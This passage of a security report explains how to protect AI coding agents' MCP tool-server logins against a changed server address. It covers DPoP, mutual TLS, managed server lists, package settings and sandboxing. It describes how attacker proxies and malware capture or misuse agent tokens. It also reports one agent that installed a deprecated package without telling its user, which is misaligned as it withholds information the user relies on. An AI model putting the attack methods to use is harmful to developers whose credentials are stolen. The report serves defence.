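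The agent first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public key in its request for a token, along with a signature that shows it has the private one. The login service then ties the access token to a hash of the public key, called its thumbprint:

*thumbprint* = SHA-256(*public key*)

The login service can put the thumbprint in the token or return it when the tool server looks up the token. The agent must then send a new signed proof with every request.

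#### What does a proof contain?

| Part of the proof | Content | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as POST | Use with another method |
| `htu` | The target address, without any query | Use at another address |
| `iat` | The time the agent made the proof | Use long afterwards |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Use more than once, if the server remembers it |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Use with a different token |
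| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if it supplies one | Use of proofs made far in advance |
| `jwk` | The agent's public key | Use of a key that doesn't belong to the token |
| Signature | A signature over the other parts | Changes to any of them |

The proof also includes its type and the signature algorithm. The tool server verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, then checks that this key has the thumbprint tied to the token. It calculates the token's hash itself and compares the address, method and time with the request it received. The server must refuse the request if any check fails.

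#### A proxy with a token it can't use

Suppose an attacker has changed Maren's entry to `https://proxy.example/mcp`. The proxy points the agent to the tracker's real login service, which ignores the unfamiliar address and issues a token for the tracker. Without DPoP, the attacker would have a working token.

With DPoP, Maren's agent sends the token together with a proof containing the following values:

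- method: `POST`
- target address: `https://proxy.example/mcp`
- time: 10:05:00
- unique identifier: a new random value
- token hash: the hash of the token in this request

The agent signs the proxy's address because that is where it is sending the request. The attacker can try to use what it received in several ways:

| What the proxy does | What the tracker's tool server does |
|---|---|
| Forwards the token and proof unchanged | Rejects them, because the proof is for `proxy.example` |
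| Replaces the address in the proof | Rejects the proof, because the signature no longer matches |
| Signs a new proof with its own key | Rejects the proof, because the token belongs to another key |
| Sends the token alone as a bearer token | Rejects it if the server supports DPoP |

The attack fails even though the login service ignored the audience and Maren noticed nothing during the login. The proxy can't forward her own requests either, so her integration stops working.

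The result in the last row depends on whether the tool server supports DPoP. Fett and colleagues warn that a server without DPoP support would probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. A login service can therefore introduce DPoP before every tool server supports it, but a captured token will still work at any server that does not.

A login service can also tie only the refresh token to the key and issue ordinary access tokens. Someone who copies the refresh token then can't use it without the key, and the tool server needs no update. This doesn't protect against Mitiga's proxy, which captures access tokens.

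#### Could the proxy turn DPoP off?

The proxy could advertise support for bearer tokens only. If the agent then requests one, the attacker gets a token that isn't bound to a key. An agent should therefore decide whether to use DPoP based on the genuine login service's metadata, which shows whether the service supports it, and not on what the tool server requests.

As a stronger safeguard, RFC 9449 allows an agent's registration to state that it always uses DPoP, and the login service must then reject any token request from that agent that lacks a DPoP proof. Changing a server address doesn't change the registration. The agent can also discard a token if the response doesn't identify it as a DPoP token.

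Some legitimate gateways would need changes too. If a company enters its own gateway's address in its agents' settings, the gateway can't forward a token and proof made for that address. It has to obtain its own token for the service behind it. MCP already requires this because it bans forwarding tokens.

### Where does DPoP fail?

#### When malware can use the key

DPoP assumes that the attacker doesn't control the agent. Fett and colleagues say its security is no longer guaranteed if an attacker can run code in the client's environment. How well DPoP protects Maren depends largely on where her agent keeps the private key.

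| Location of the key | Malware that runs once | Malware that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Copies the key and tokens, then uses them elsewhere | Does the same, and copies any replacements |
| Credential store that checks the program | Has to get past the check or persuade the user to allow access | Has more time to do so |
| Security chip | Can't copy the key, but may sign some proofs in advance | May request new signatures while the machine is running |

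A key stored in a file next to the token adds little protection against an install script, since the script can copy both. It would still help against an attacker who changes the address through a repository or text file but can't read Maren's files, because the proxy would receive the token but not the key.

A key in hardware is better because no program can copy it. Malware may still be able to get signatures from the chip, as the agent does. It could then send its own requests from Maren's machine or pass the signatures to the attacker. Chrome's device-bound sessions have the same limit, but a hardware key still forces the attacker to keep malware running.

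Malware that can use the key only briefly might sign proofs dated for later. Each proof for use with an access token includes that token's hash, so it stops working when the token expires. An attacker could also prepare proofs for a refresh token and use one to get a new access token. But the attacker couldn't have signed a proof for the new token in advance, because its hash wasn't yet known.

Servers can block proofs prepared in advance by choosing a value, changing it often, and requiring the agent to include the latest value in each proof. An attacker then can't sign a valid proof before the server issues that value. Fett and colleagues advise services that don't do this to issue only short-lived access tokens.

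#### When a proof covers too little

A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body. In MCP, an agent sends every tool call as a POST request to the same address, so a valid proof sent with a request to list bugs would also match a request to delete one.

A proxy at a different address can't use the proofs it receives to access the tracker, because the agent signed them for the proxy's address. But malware could leave the tracker's address unchanged, send the agent's traffic through a proxy, and install a certificate that lets the proxy read it. The agent would then sign for the real address, and the proxy could change the request and forward it with the genuine proof.

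A server that remembers each proof's identifier will accept each proof only once, so the attacker would have to use the proof before Maren's request arrives or in place of that request. Fett and colleagues say such strict checks aren't always feasible when several machines share one address. The attacker in this example also needs much more access than editing a settings file requires.

#### When the attacker gets the authorization code

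An attacker who interferes with the login can tie a token to a different key. For example, false login details could lead Maren's agent to send the authorization code and PKCE verifier to the attacker's token endpoint.

The attacker cannot reuse the agent's DPoP proof, because it names the false endpoint, but they can create a new key pair, sign their own proof and exchange the code at the genuine endpoint. The login service then issues a token tied to the attacker's key, so the attacker passes every later DPoP check.

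As an optional defence, RFC 9449 lets the agent add its key's thumbprint to the login URL in a parameter called `dpop_jkt`. The login service stores the thumbprint with the authorization code and must reject a token request that uses a different key. An attacker who has the code and the verifier then can't exchange them for a token without the agent's private key.

This would help when a login service doesn't return its issuer, so the agent can't make the issuer check. The code would still be tied to the agent's key if the service supports `dpop_jkt`. The agent should send this parameter even if the metadata doesn't mention DPoP, since false metadata could leave DPoP out.

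Binding the code doesn't help in these cases:

- The false details send Maren's browser to the attacker's page first. That page can replace the thumbprint with the attacker's before it redirects her to the genuine login.
- The attacker runs a separate login service and has registered its own program with the tracker. The program starts the genuine login with its own key, so nothing has to be replaced.
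- Malware can use the agent's private key.

An agent can avoid sending the thumbprint through the browser by first submitting the login request directly to the login service. But it gets the address for that request from the same metadata, so false metadata can redirect that request too. The agent still has to verify which login service it is using.

### Is mutual TLS a better choice?

Mutual TLS, described in RFC 8705, ties a token to a certificate that the agent presents when it opens an encrypted connection. go-oidc-provider's *Sender constraint* lists mutual TLS and DPoP as ways to make a leaked token useless without a key. If Maren's agent connects to a proxy, the proxy has to open its own connection to the tracker, and it can't present the agent's certificate there because it doesn't have the private key.

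Mutual TLS protects the whole connection, including the body of each request, so a proxy that relies on an installed certificate couldn't change Maren's requests and pass them on as the agent's. Malware that can use the agent's private key would defeat mutual TLS as well.

DPoP is easier to introduce than mutual TLS because it uses ordinary HTTP headers. With mutual TLS, each agent needs a certificate, and the tool server has to know which certificate the agent used, which is harder when a load balancer or other machine handles the encrypted connection for it. Mutual TLS may suit a company that already manages certificates on its laptops, but DPoP is the more realistic choice for agents that connect to many unrelated services.

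### Has MCP adopted DPoP?

As of early December 2026, the Model Context Protocol had not officially adopted DPoP. Under its current rules, agents send access tokens as bearer tokens, and neither of the two official extensions on its authorization extensions page is DPoP. In late November, its index of proposals also listed no DPoP proposal as accepted or final.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, a new group on agent identity, which was still forming, is meant to finish the DPoP specification and encourage its use. An earlier group had covered DPoP along with several other methods. The Model Context Protocol directory listed that group's work as "completed" in June, but the DPoP specification was evidently still unfinished.

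The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027, after the maintainers dropped an earlier target of December 2026. Their review closes in mid-January, which leaves little time for a proposal they haven't accepted. DPoP could arrive separately as an extension, because extensions don't have to follow the main release schedule. The roadmap describes its plans as current thinking, not firm commitments.

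Some of the software needed for this already exists. Frontegg, a login software company, publishes an add-on that adds DPoP support to agents built with an MCP software kit. Documentation for MCP's Go kit, copied on Tessl, lists fields for declaring that a tool server supports DPoP or mutual TLS. These fields only declare support, so the agent, login service and tool server would still have to implement the feature.

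A competing proposal, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), combines the credential and the proof in one package that also works without HTTP. Remote MCP servers already use HTTP, so this would help Maren's tracker less than it would help systems that use other connections.

### What would Enterprise-Managed Authorization change?

Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets a company decide centrally which tool servers its employees' agents may use. It relies on the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to work applications. This could move that decision out of a file on Maren's laptop.

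In Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Maren signs in to her agent with her work account. When the agent needs the tracker, it requests permission from the identity provider, which checks the company's list of approved servers and Maren's access rights. If the provider approves the request, it issues a short signed statement. The agent exchanges this statement for an access token at the tracker's login service, so Maren doesn't see a separate consent page.

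This extension is further along than DPoP. It became stable in June 2026, and Okta is the first supported identity provider, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. Supported clients include Claude Code and VS Code, and the services include Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Companies have to turn it on. In June, Anthropic still described its version as a beta with a waiting list for Team and Enterprise customers.

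#### Would it stop a changed address?

An edited file would not be enough if the identity provider checked the tool server's address. Suppose Maren's agent reaches `proxy.example`, which names the tracker's real login service. When the agent asks the identity provider for access to a tool server at `proxy.example`, the provider refuses because that address isn't on the company's approved list, and the attacker receives no token. An install script on Maren's laptop can't add the proxy to the list.

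The check may be less precise. The draft standard for the underlying method, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), requires a request to name the login service but makes the tool server's address optional. If the identity provider checks only that the company trusts `login.tracker.example`, it could approve the request, and the agent could then send the resulting token to the proxy.

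In that case, the attack would be harder to notice. WorkOS explains that when a tool server rejects a request that lacks a token, Claude gets one in the background and tries again without asking the user. Maren would not see the unexpected login page that might have warned her. A company should therefore confirm that its identity provider checks the exact tool server, not just its login service.

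The proxy might also avoid the new process by omitting the genuine tool server's notice that it requires Enterprise-Managed Authorization. If the agent then falls back to an ordinary login, the old attack works again. The tracker's login service could prevent this by refusing ordinary agent logins for the company's accounts. The agent could also follow a company setting that forbids the fallback.

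#### What happens to a stolen token?

The access token may still be a bearer token. In the draft's example, the signed statement lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours, but each service chooses its own limits.

According to the Model Context Protocol page, revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately. That is plausible for new tokens, because the provider can refuse to issue another statement. But the tracker's login service issues the access token, so a token an attacker already has may keep working until it expires or the service revokes it.

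Parecki and colleagues describe an optional way to add DPoP. The agent can tie the signed statement to its key, and the login service can then issue an access token tied to the same key. The identity provider would control which server Maren's agent can get a token for, and DPoP would make that token useless to a proxy that lacks the key.

The draft also advises using this method only for programs that can keep a secret of their own. A program on Maren's laptop normally can't, but an online service run by the agent's maker can. Enterprise-Managed Authorization may therefore suit servers that a company connects through Claude's online accounts better than a server entry that Maren adds to a local file. A company that allows both kinds of connection would still have to protect the local one.

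## What can developers and organisations do now?

The most direct protection against a changed address is a list of permitted tool servers that only an administrator can edit. Claude Code supports these lists, and a developer working alone can set one up in under an hour. The list doesn't stop malware from copying tokens or other files, so it works best alongside safer package settings, isolation and limited permissions at the service.

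### Before installation

#### Blocking install scripts

Current versions of npm, pnpm and Bun block most install scripts from dependencies by default.

| Package manager | Install scripts from dependencies | Delay before installing a new release |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocked unless the project allows them | None by default |
| pnpm 11 | Blocked unless the project allows them | One day by default |
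| Bun | Blocked, except for a built-in list of popular packages and any the project allows | Best set explicitly |

According to Robert, who checked the release dates, pnpm made this change in January 2025, eighteen months before npm.

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that `npm approve-scripts` saves a developer's approvals in the project's `package.json`. By default, each approval covers one version of a package, so the next release needs a new one. If a script has no approval, npm skips it, prints a warning and finishes the installation. Socket notes that a stricter setting turns the warning into an error. Socket also reports that Miasma ran code without a declared install script by using a build file that npm processed automatically, a route that npm 12 also blocks.

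npm 12 still runs the project's own install-time code. If Maren clones an unfamiliar repository and types `npm install`, the repository can run a script at once. It can also include a `package.json` that already approves a malicious dependency. She can prevent both with `npm install --ignore-scripts`, which overrides the approvals. Putting the same setting in her own `~/.npmrc` is weaker, because a repository's `.npmrc` takes priority over it.

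Bun's built-in list applies only to packages from npm, and a project's own list replaces it, according to Bun's *Add a trusted dependency*. Nesbitt (2026), in *Install script allowlists*, warns that adding a package with `bun add --trust` also trusts the packages it depends on.

OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* calls npm's changes good but also "in part, theatre". The biggest gap is that they don't stop malicious code that runs when a program imports or starts the package. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped `codexui-android`, for example, because it stole Codex tokens when the developer started it. These settings also don't apply to editor extensions, such as the malicious copy of Claude Code's extension in Cursor's marketplace.

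#### Waiting and pinning

Waiting before installing new releases helps because people often find malicious ones quickly. According to pnpm, registries usually remove them within an hour. A one-day delay would have avoided Cline 2.3.0, which was available for eight hours. The same delay would not stop malicious code that goes unnoticed for more than a day, including code that runs on import.

University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* recommends waiting three days before installing a newly released package version. npm's `min-release-age` is set in days, but pnpm's `minimumReleaseAge` is set in minutes, so copying the value 3 from npm to pnpm sets a delay of only three minutes.

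The delay also holds up security fixes. If it blocks a fix, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version and warns the user, who can exempt that package. pnpm can add the exemption automatically when it fixes a known vulnerability.

Pinning means recording an exact version and installing only that one. By default, npm saves a new dependency with a `^` before the version number, which permits later minor releases. The `save-exact` setting omits the `^`, and a lockfile also records the versions of indirect dependencies. Pinning prevents unexpected updates, but if the recorded version is malicious, every new installation will include the malware.

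Many local tool servers start through `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. makandra cards' *Baseline npm security* warns that `npx` ignores the project's settings and can run a newly compromised release the next time the agent starts the server. Blocking install scripts doesn't help much, since `npx` runs the package anyway. Installing the server as a project dependency is safer because the lockfile and the delay then apply to it.

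### Isolating agents and installations

A container is an isolated environment with its own files. If Maren installs packages in a container that can access her project but not her home directory, a malicious script can't edit her real `~/.claude.json` or read the tokens in it. A separate user account gives similar protection if it can't write to her main account's files.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, recommends running tools in a sandbox and denying them any files and internal networks they don't need. The details matter for agent settings:

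- If the agent and the installation share a container, a malicious package can edit the agent's settings there. They need separate containers or accounts, or a server list that neither can change.
- A package can still write to the project folder. It could add a hook or change `.mcp.json`, and an agent outside the container might load the change if Maren had already trusted the folder.
- Mounting the whole home directory for convenience removes most of the protection.

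NSA also recommends a filter that allows outgoing connections only to specific addresses. If Maren's agent can reach only its model, the tracker and the tracker's login service, a changed entry that points to `proxy.example` fails. A proxy inside the container could still capture a token, but would have to send it out through a permitted service. A filter that allows all of GitHub gives the attacker such a route, since anyone can create a GitHub account.

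For private data, the NSA prefers a tool server that runs locally. Running the server locally removes the remote address from the settings, but an attacker can change the command that starts the server as easily as a URL, so a local server also needs isolation.

### Would a managed server list refuse a changed address?

It depends on whether the list matches servers by address or by name. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes three main ways to control Claude Code's servers:

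- `managed-mcp.json` defines a fixed set. Claude Code ignores servers that users add themselves. The file is in a system directory that takes administrator rights to change.
- `managedMcpServers` gives every user certain remote servers, which take priority over user and project entries with the same names. Users can still add others. It requires version 2.1.259 or later.
- `allowedMcpServers` lists what users may add. An administrator can lock this list with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, so that Claude Code ignores any additions in users' own settings.

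Suppose a malicious program changes Maren's `tracker` entry from `mcp.tracker.example` to `proxy.example`, without changing its name:

| What the administrator has set up | What Claude Code does with the changed entry |
|---|---|
| A fixed set | Ignores it |
| A provided server called `tracker` | Ignores it and uses the company's entry |
| A locked list with the tracker's address | Refuses it |
| A locked list with only the name `tracker` | Accepts it |
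| An unlocked list with the tracker's address | Refuses it, unless the program also adds the proxy to Maren's own list |
| A locked list that allows any port on localhost | Refuses `proxy.example`, but would accept a local proxy |

Anthropic warns that matching by name is "not a security control", because anyone who edits the file can choose the name. Once a list contains at least one address, remote servers have to match by address, not by name.

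For local servers, Claude Code compares the command and every argument, but not the environment variables in the entry. An entry can set variables that make Node.js, which runs many tool servers, load extra code at startup. An administrator can avoid this by defining the server in the fixed set.

An address list may also miss a change to the login settings. A Claude Code entry can specify where to find the login details, but Anthropic describes matching remote servers only by URL. A program could therefore keep the tracker's address and point the agent to false login details. Anthropic doesn't say whether the list would detect this. A server provided by the company avoids the problem because the company writes the whole entry.

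If a list blocks a server that used to work, the server disappears from Claude Code without warning, as Anthropic notes. Maren would lose her tracker but wouldn't know that someone had changed the address. The company should tell its developers to report a missing server instead of adding it again.

Administrators can install these files through device management or send most of the settings from Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the service can't deliver `managed-mcp.json` and applies the same settings to everyone. On a machine's first launch, a session may also start before the settings arrive. A company with device management should use it for the server list.

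None of these lists controls the connectors that Claude's desktop app passes to its own coding sessions. Administrators manage those connectors in the organisation's Claude account.

#### Other agents

PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* compares Claude Code's managed settings with Codex's equivalent file, `requirements.toml`. In early 2026 versions, `requirements.toml` could require both a server's name and its address or command to match, so Codex would refuse a server whose address had changed.

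An administrator can test any agent, including Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI, by setting up a harmless server at a second address and pointing an approved entry to it. If the agent connects, the list of approved servers matches only names.

#### Agents also choose servers badly

A list also limits which servers an agent can add by itself. The security company Glow examined real coding sessions with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other products, and found that agents were installing tool servers whose makers had abandoned them (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*).

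In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to take the package's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. One agent looked the package up, found that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that controls a web browser, where injected text could make the agent run any command on the machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix it. The flaws have no CVE identifiers, so ordinary vulnerability scanners are likely to miss them.

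Glow looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server was installed or suggested, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents choose such servers. The packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025, but many of those may have been automated. Still, the finding is a good reason to approve servers by exact address or command. The NSA also advises choosing supported projects and keeping an inventory of every tool server and its version.

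### Limiting what a token can do at the service

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a beta list of the ten main MCP risks. It includes long-lived tokens, permissions that grow over time, compromised dependencies and unapproved "shadow" servers. Neither OWASP's list nor NSA's guidance treats a changed server address as a separate risk, but following their advice on tokens still limits the damage from such a change.

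| Setting at the service | Attacker with one captured access token | Attacker while the address stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only scopes | Can read but not change data | Can read but not change data |
| One-hour tokens | Loses access within an hour | Gets each new token |
| A list of approved client programs | Usually not affected | Can't use a proxy that registers its own program |
| A list of approved networks | Can't use the token elsewhere | Can still use a proxy on the developer's machine |

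Narrow scopes are the only setting here that limits the attacker in both cases. Maren could start by giving the agent read access to issues and add write access only when a task needs it. A company can go further by turning off write tools that its developers don't use.

Some services don't offer permissions this precise. NSA's example is GitHub's tool server, which could receive read and write access to all of a user's public and private repositories. A separate GitHub account with access to only a few repositories would limit the damage.

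Companies also need to check how long each service's tokens last. The NSA points out that MCP leaves token expiry and revocation largely to implementers, so two services that follow the standard can handle them very differently.

### Putting a gateway in between

Organisations can place a server called a gateway between their agents and the services those agents use, such as an issue tracker. The gateway logs in to each service and keeps the service's token, while the agent receives a token that works only at the gateway. An attacker who steals the agent's token can't use it directly at the service. The organisation can also use the gateway to block dangerous actions, record every request and disable a stolen token in one place.

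Using a gateway doesn't always reduce the damage from a stolen token. If the gateway connects Maren to the tracker, GitHub and Figma, a stolen gateway token may give access to all three, whereas a stolen tracker token gives access only to the tracker. The gateway should therefore issue a separate token for each service, or at least limit each token to the tools the developer needs.

The gateway's address is also in the agent's settings. If a malicious program replaces `gateway.company.example` with `proxy.example`, the agent may send its gateway token to the attacker. A locked list of allowed addresses prevents this. The gateway can also accept connections only from company laptops that present a certificate, which stops an attacker from using the token on another computer. The certificate check may not stop malware on Maren's laptop that can also use the certificate.

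Individuals can run a gateway on their own machine. McpMux's *MCP Server Registry & Marketplace* describes a free program that keeps credentials in the operating system's keychain and gives every agent a single localhost address. This removes API keys from the settings files. But other programs on the machine might also be able to send requests to the gateway unless it checks which program is calling. An entry that points to the gateway on localhost also looks much like one that points to Mitiga's proxy, so the user has to remember the right port.

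JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a setup in which administrators approve servers in a central catalogue, and Claude Code's managed list permits JFrog's guard program by its exact command. A gateway that holds everyone's credentials is a valuable target for attackers. The NSA says security proxies for MCP are still immature and advises caution with sensitive data.

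### What should a lone developer or a company choose?

The times below are rough estimates for planning, not measurements.

#### A lone developer

Maren, working alone with three remote tool servers, should begin with these steps:

1. Update to npm 12 and set `min-release-age=3`, or use pnpm 11 with a longer delay than its default. This takes about 15 minutes.
2. Put the three servers in `managed-mcp.json`, without any tokens. This takes about 30 minutes. She then needs her administrator password to add or change a server, and any connectors from her Claude account stop loading unless she allows them separately.
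3. Approve only the scopes she needs, which takes no extra time.
4. Set up a container for installing packages and opening unfamiliar repositories. This takes about four hours, plus perhaps ten minutes a week.

The work takes about 13 hours in the first year and involves no licence fees. If she has only an hour, she should do the first three steps. The managed file protects her only if `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, requires a password. Otherwise, an install script could rewrite that file too.

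A gateway isn't worth the trouble for three servers that already use OAuth. It would add another program to update without protecting the address any better than the managed file does.

#### A company of 500

If 200 of the company's 500 employees use coding agents, the company should provide its common servers through `managedMcpServers` and add a locked list of allowed addresses for any others. This gives developers some choice and makes Claude Code block a server whose address has changed, whatever the server is called.

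| Measure | Staff time in the first year |
|---|---|
| Shared package settings | 40 hours |
| Managed server lists, with two hours of reviews a week | 160 hours |
| Standard development containers | 240 hours |
| Scopes, token lifetimes and network rules at each service | 60 hours |
| Time developers lose, at three minutes each per week | 480 hours |
| Total | 980 hours |

At $100 an hour, this comes to $98,000, or $490 for each person who uses an agent. Almost half the cost is developers' lost time. If the restrictions took up ten minutes of each developer's week instead of three, the total would rise from 980 hours to about 2,100. It would therefore be worthwhile to answer requests for new servers quickly, also because people would be tempted to look for ways around the list if reviews were slow.

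The company should start with the managed lists, which cost less than the containers and can reach every laptop within days. It should add a gateway only if an important service lacks narrow scopes or useful logs. Besides any licence fee, the company would need someone to keep the gateway running, because an outage would cut off all the agents that depend on it.
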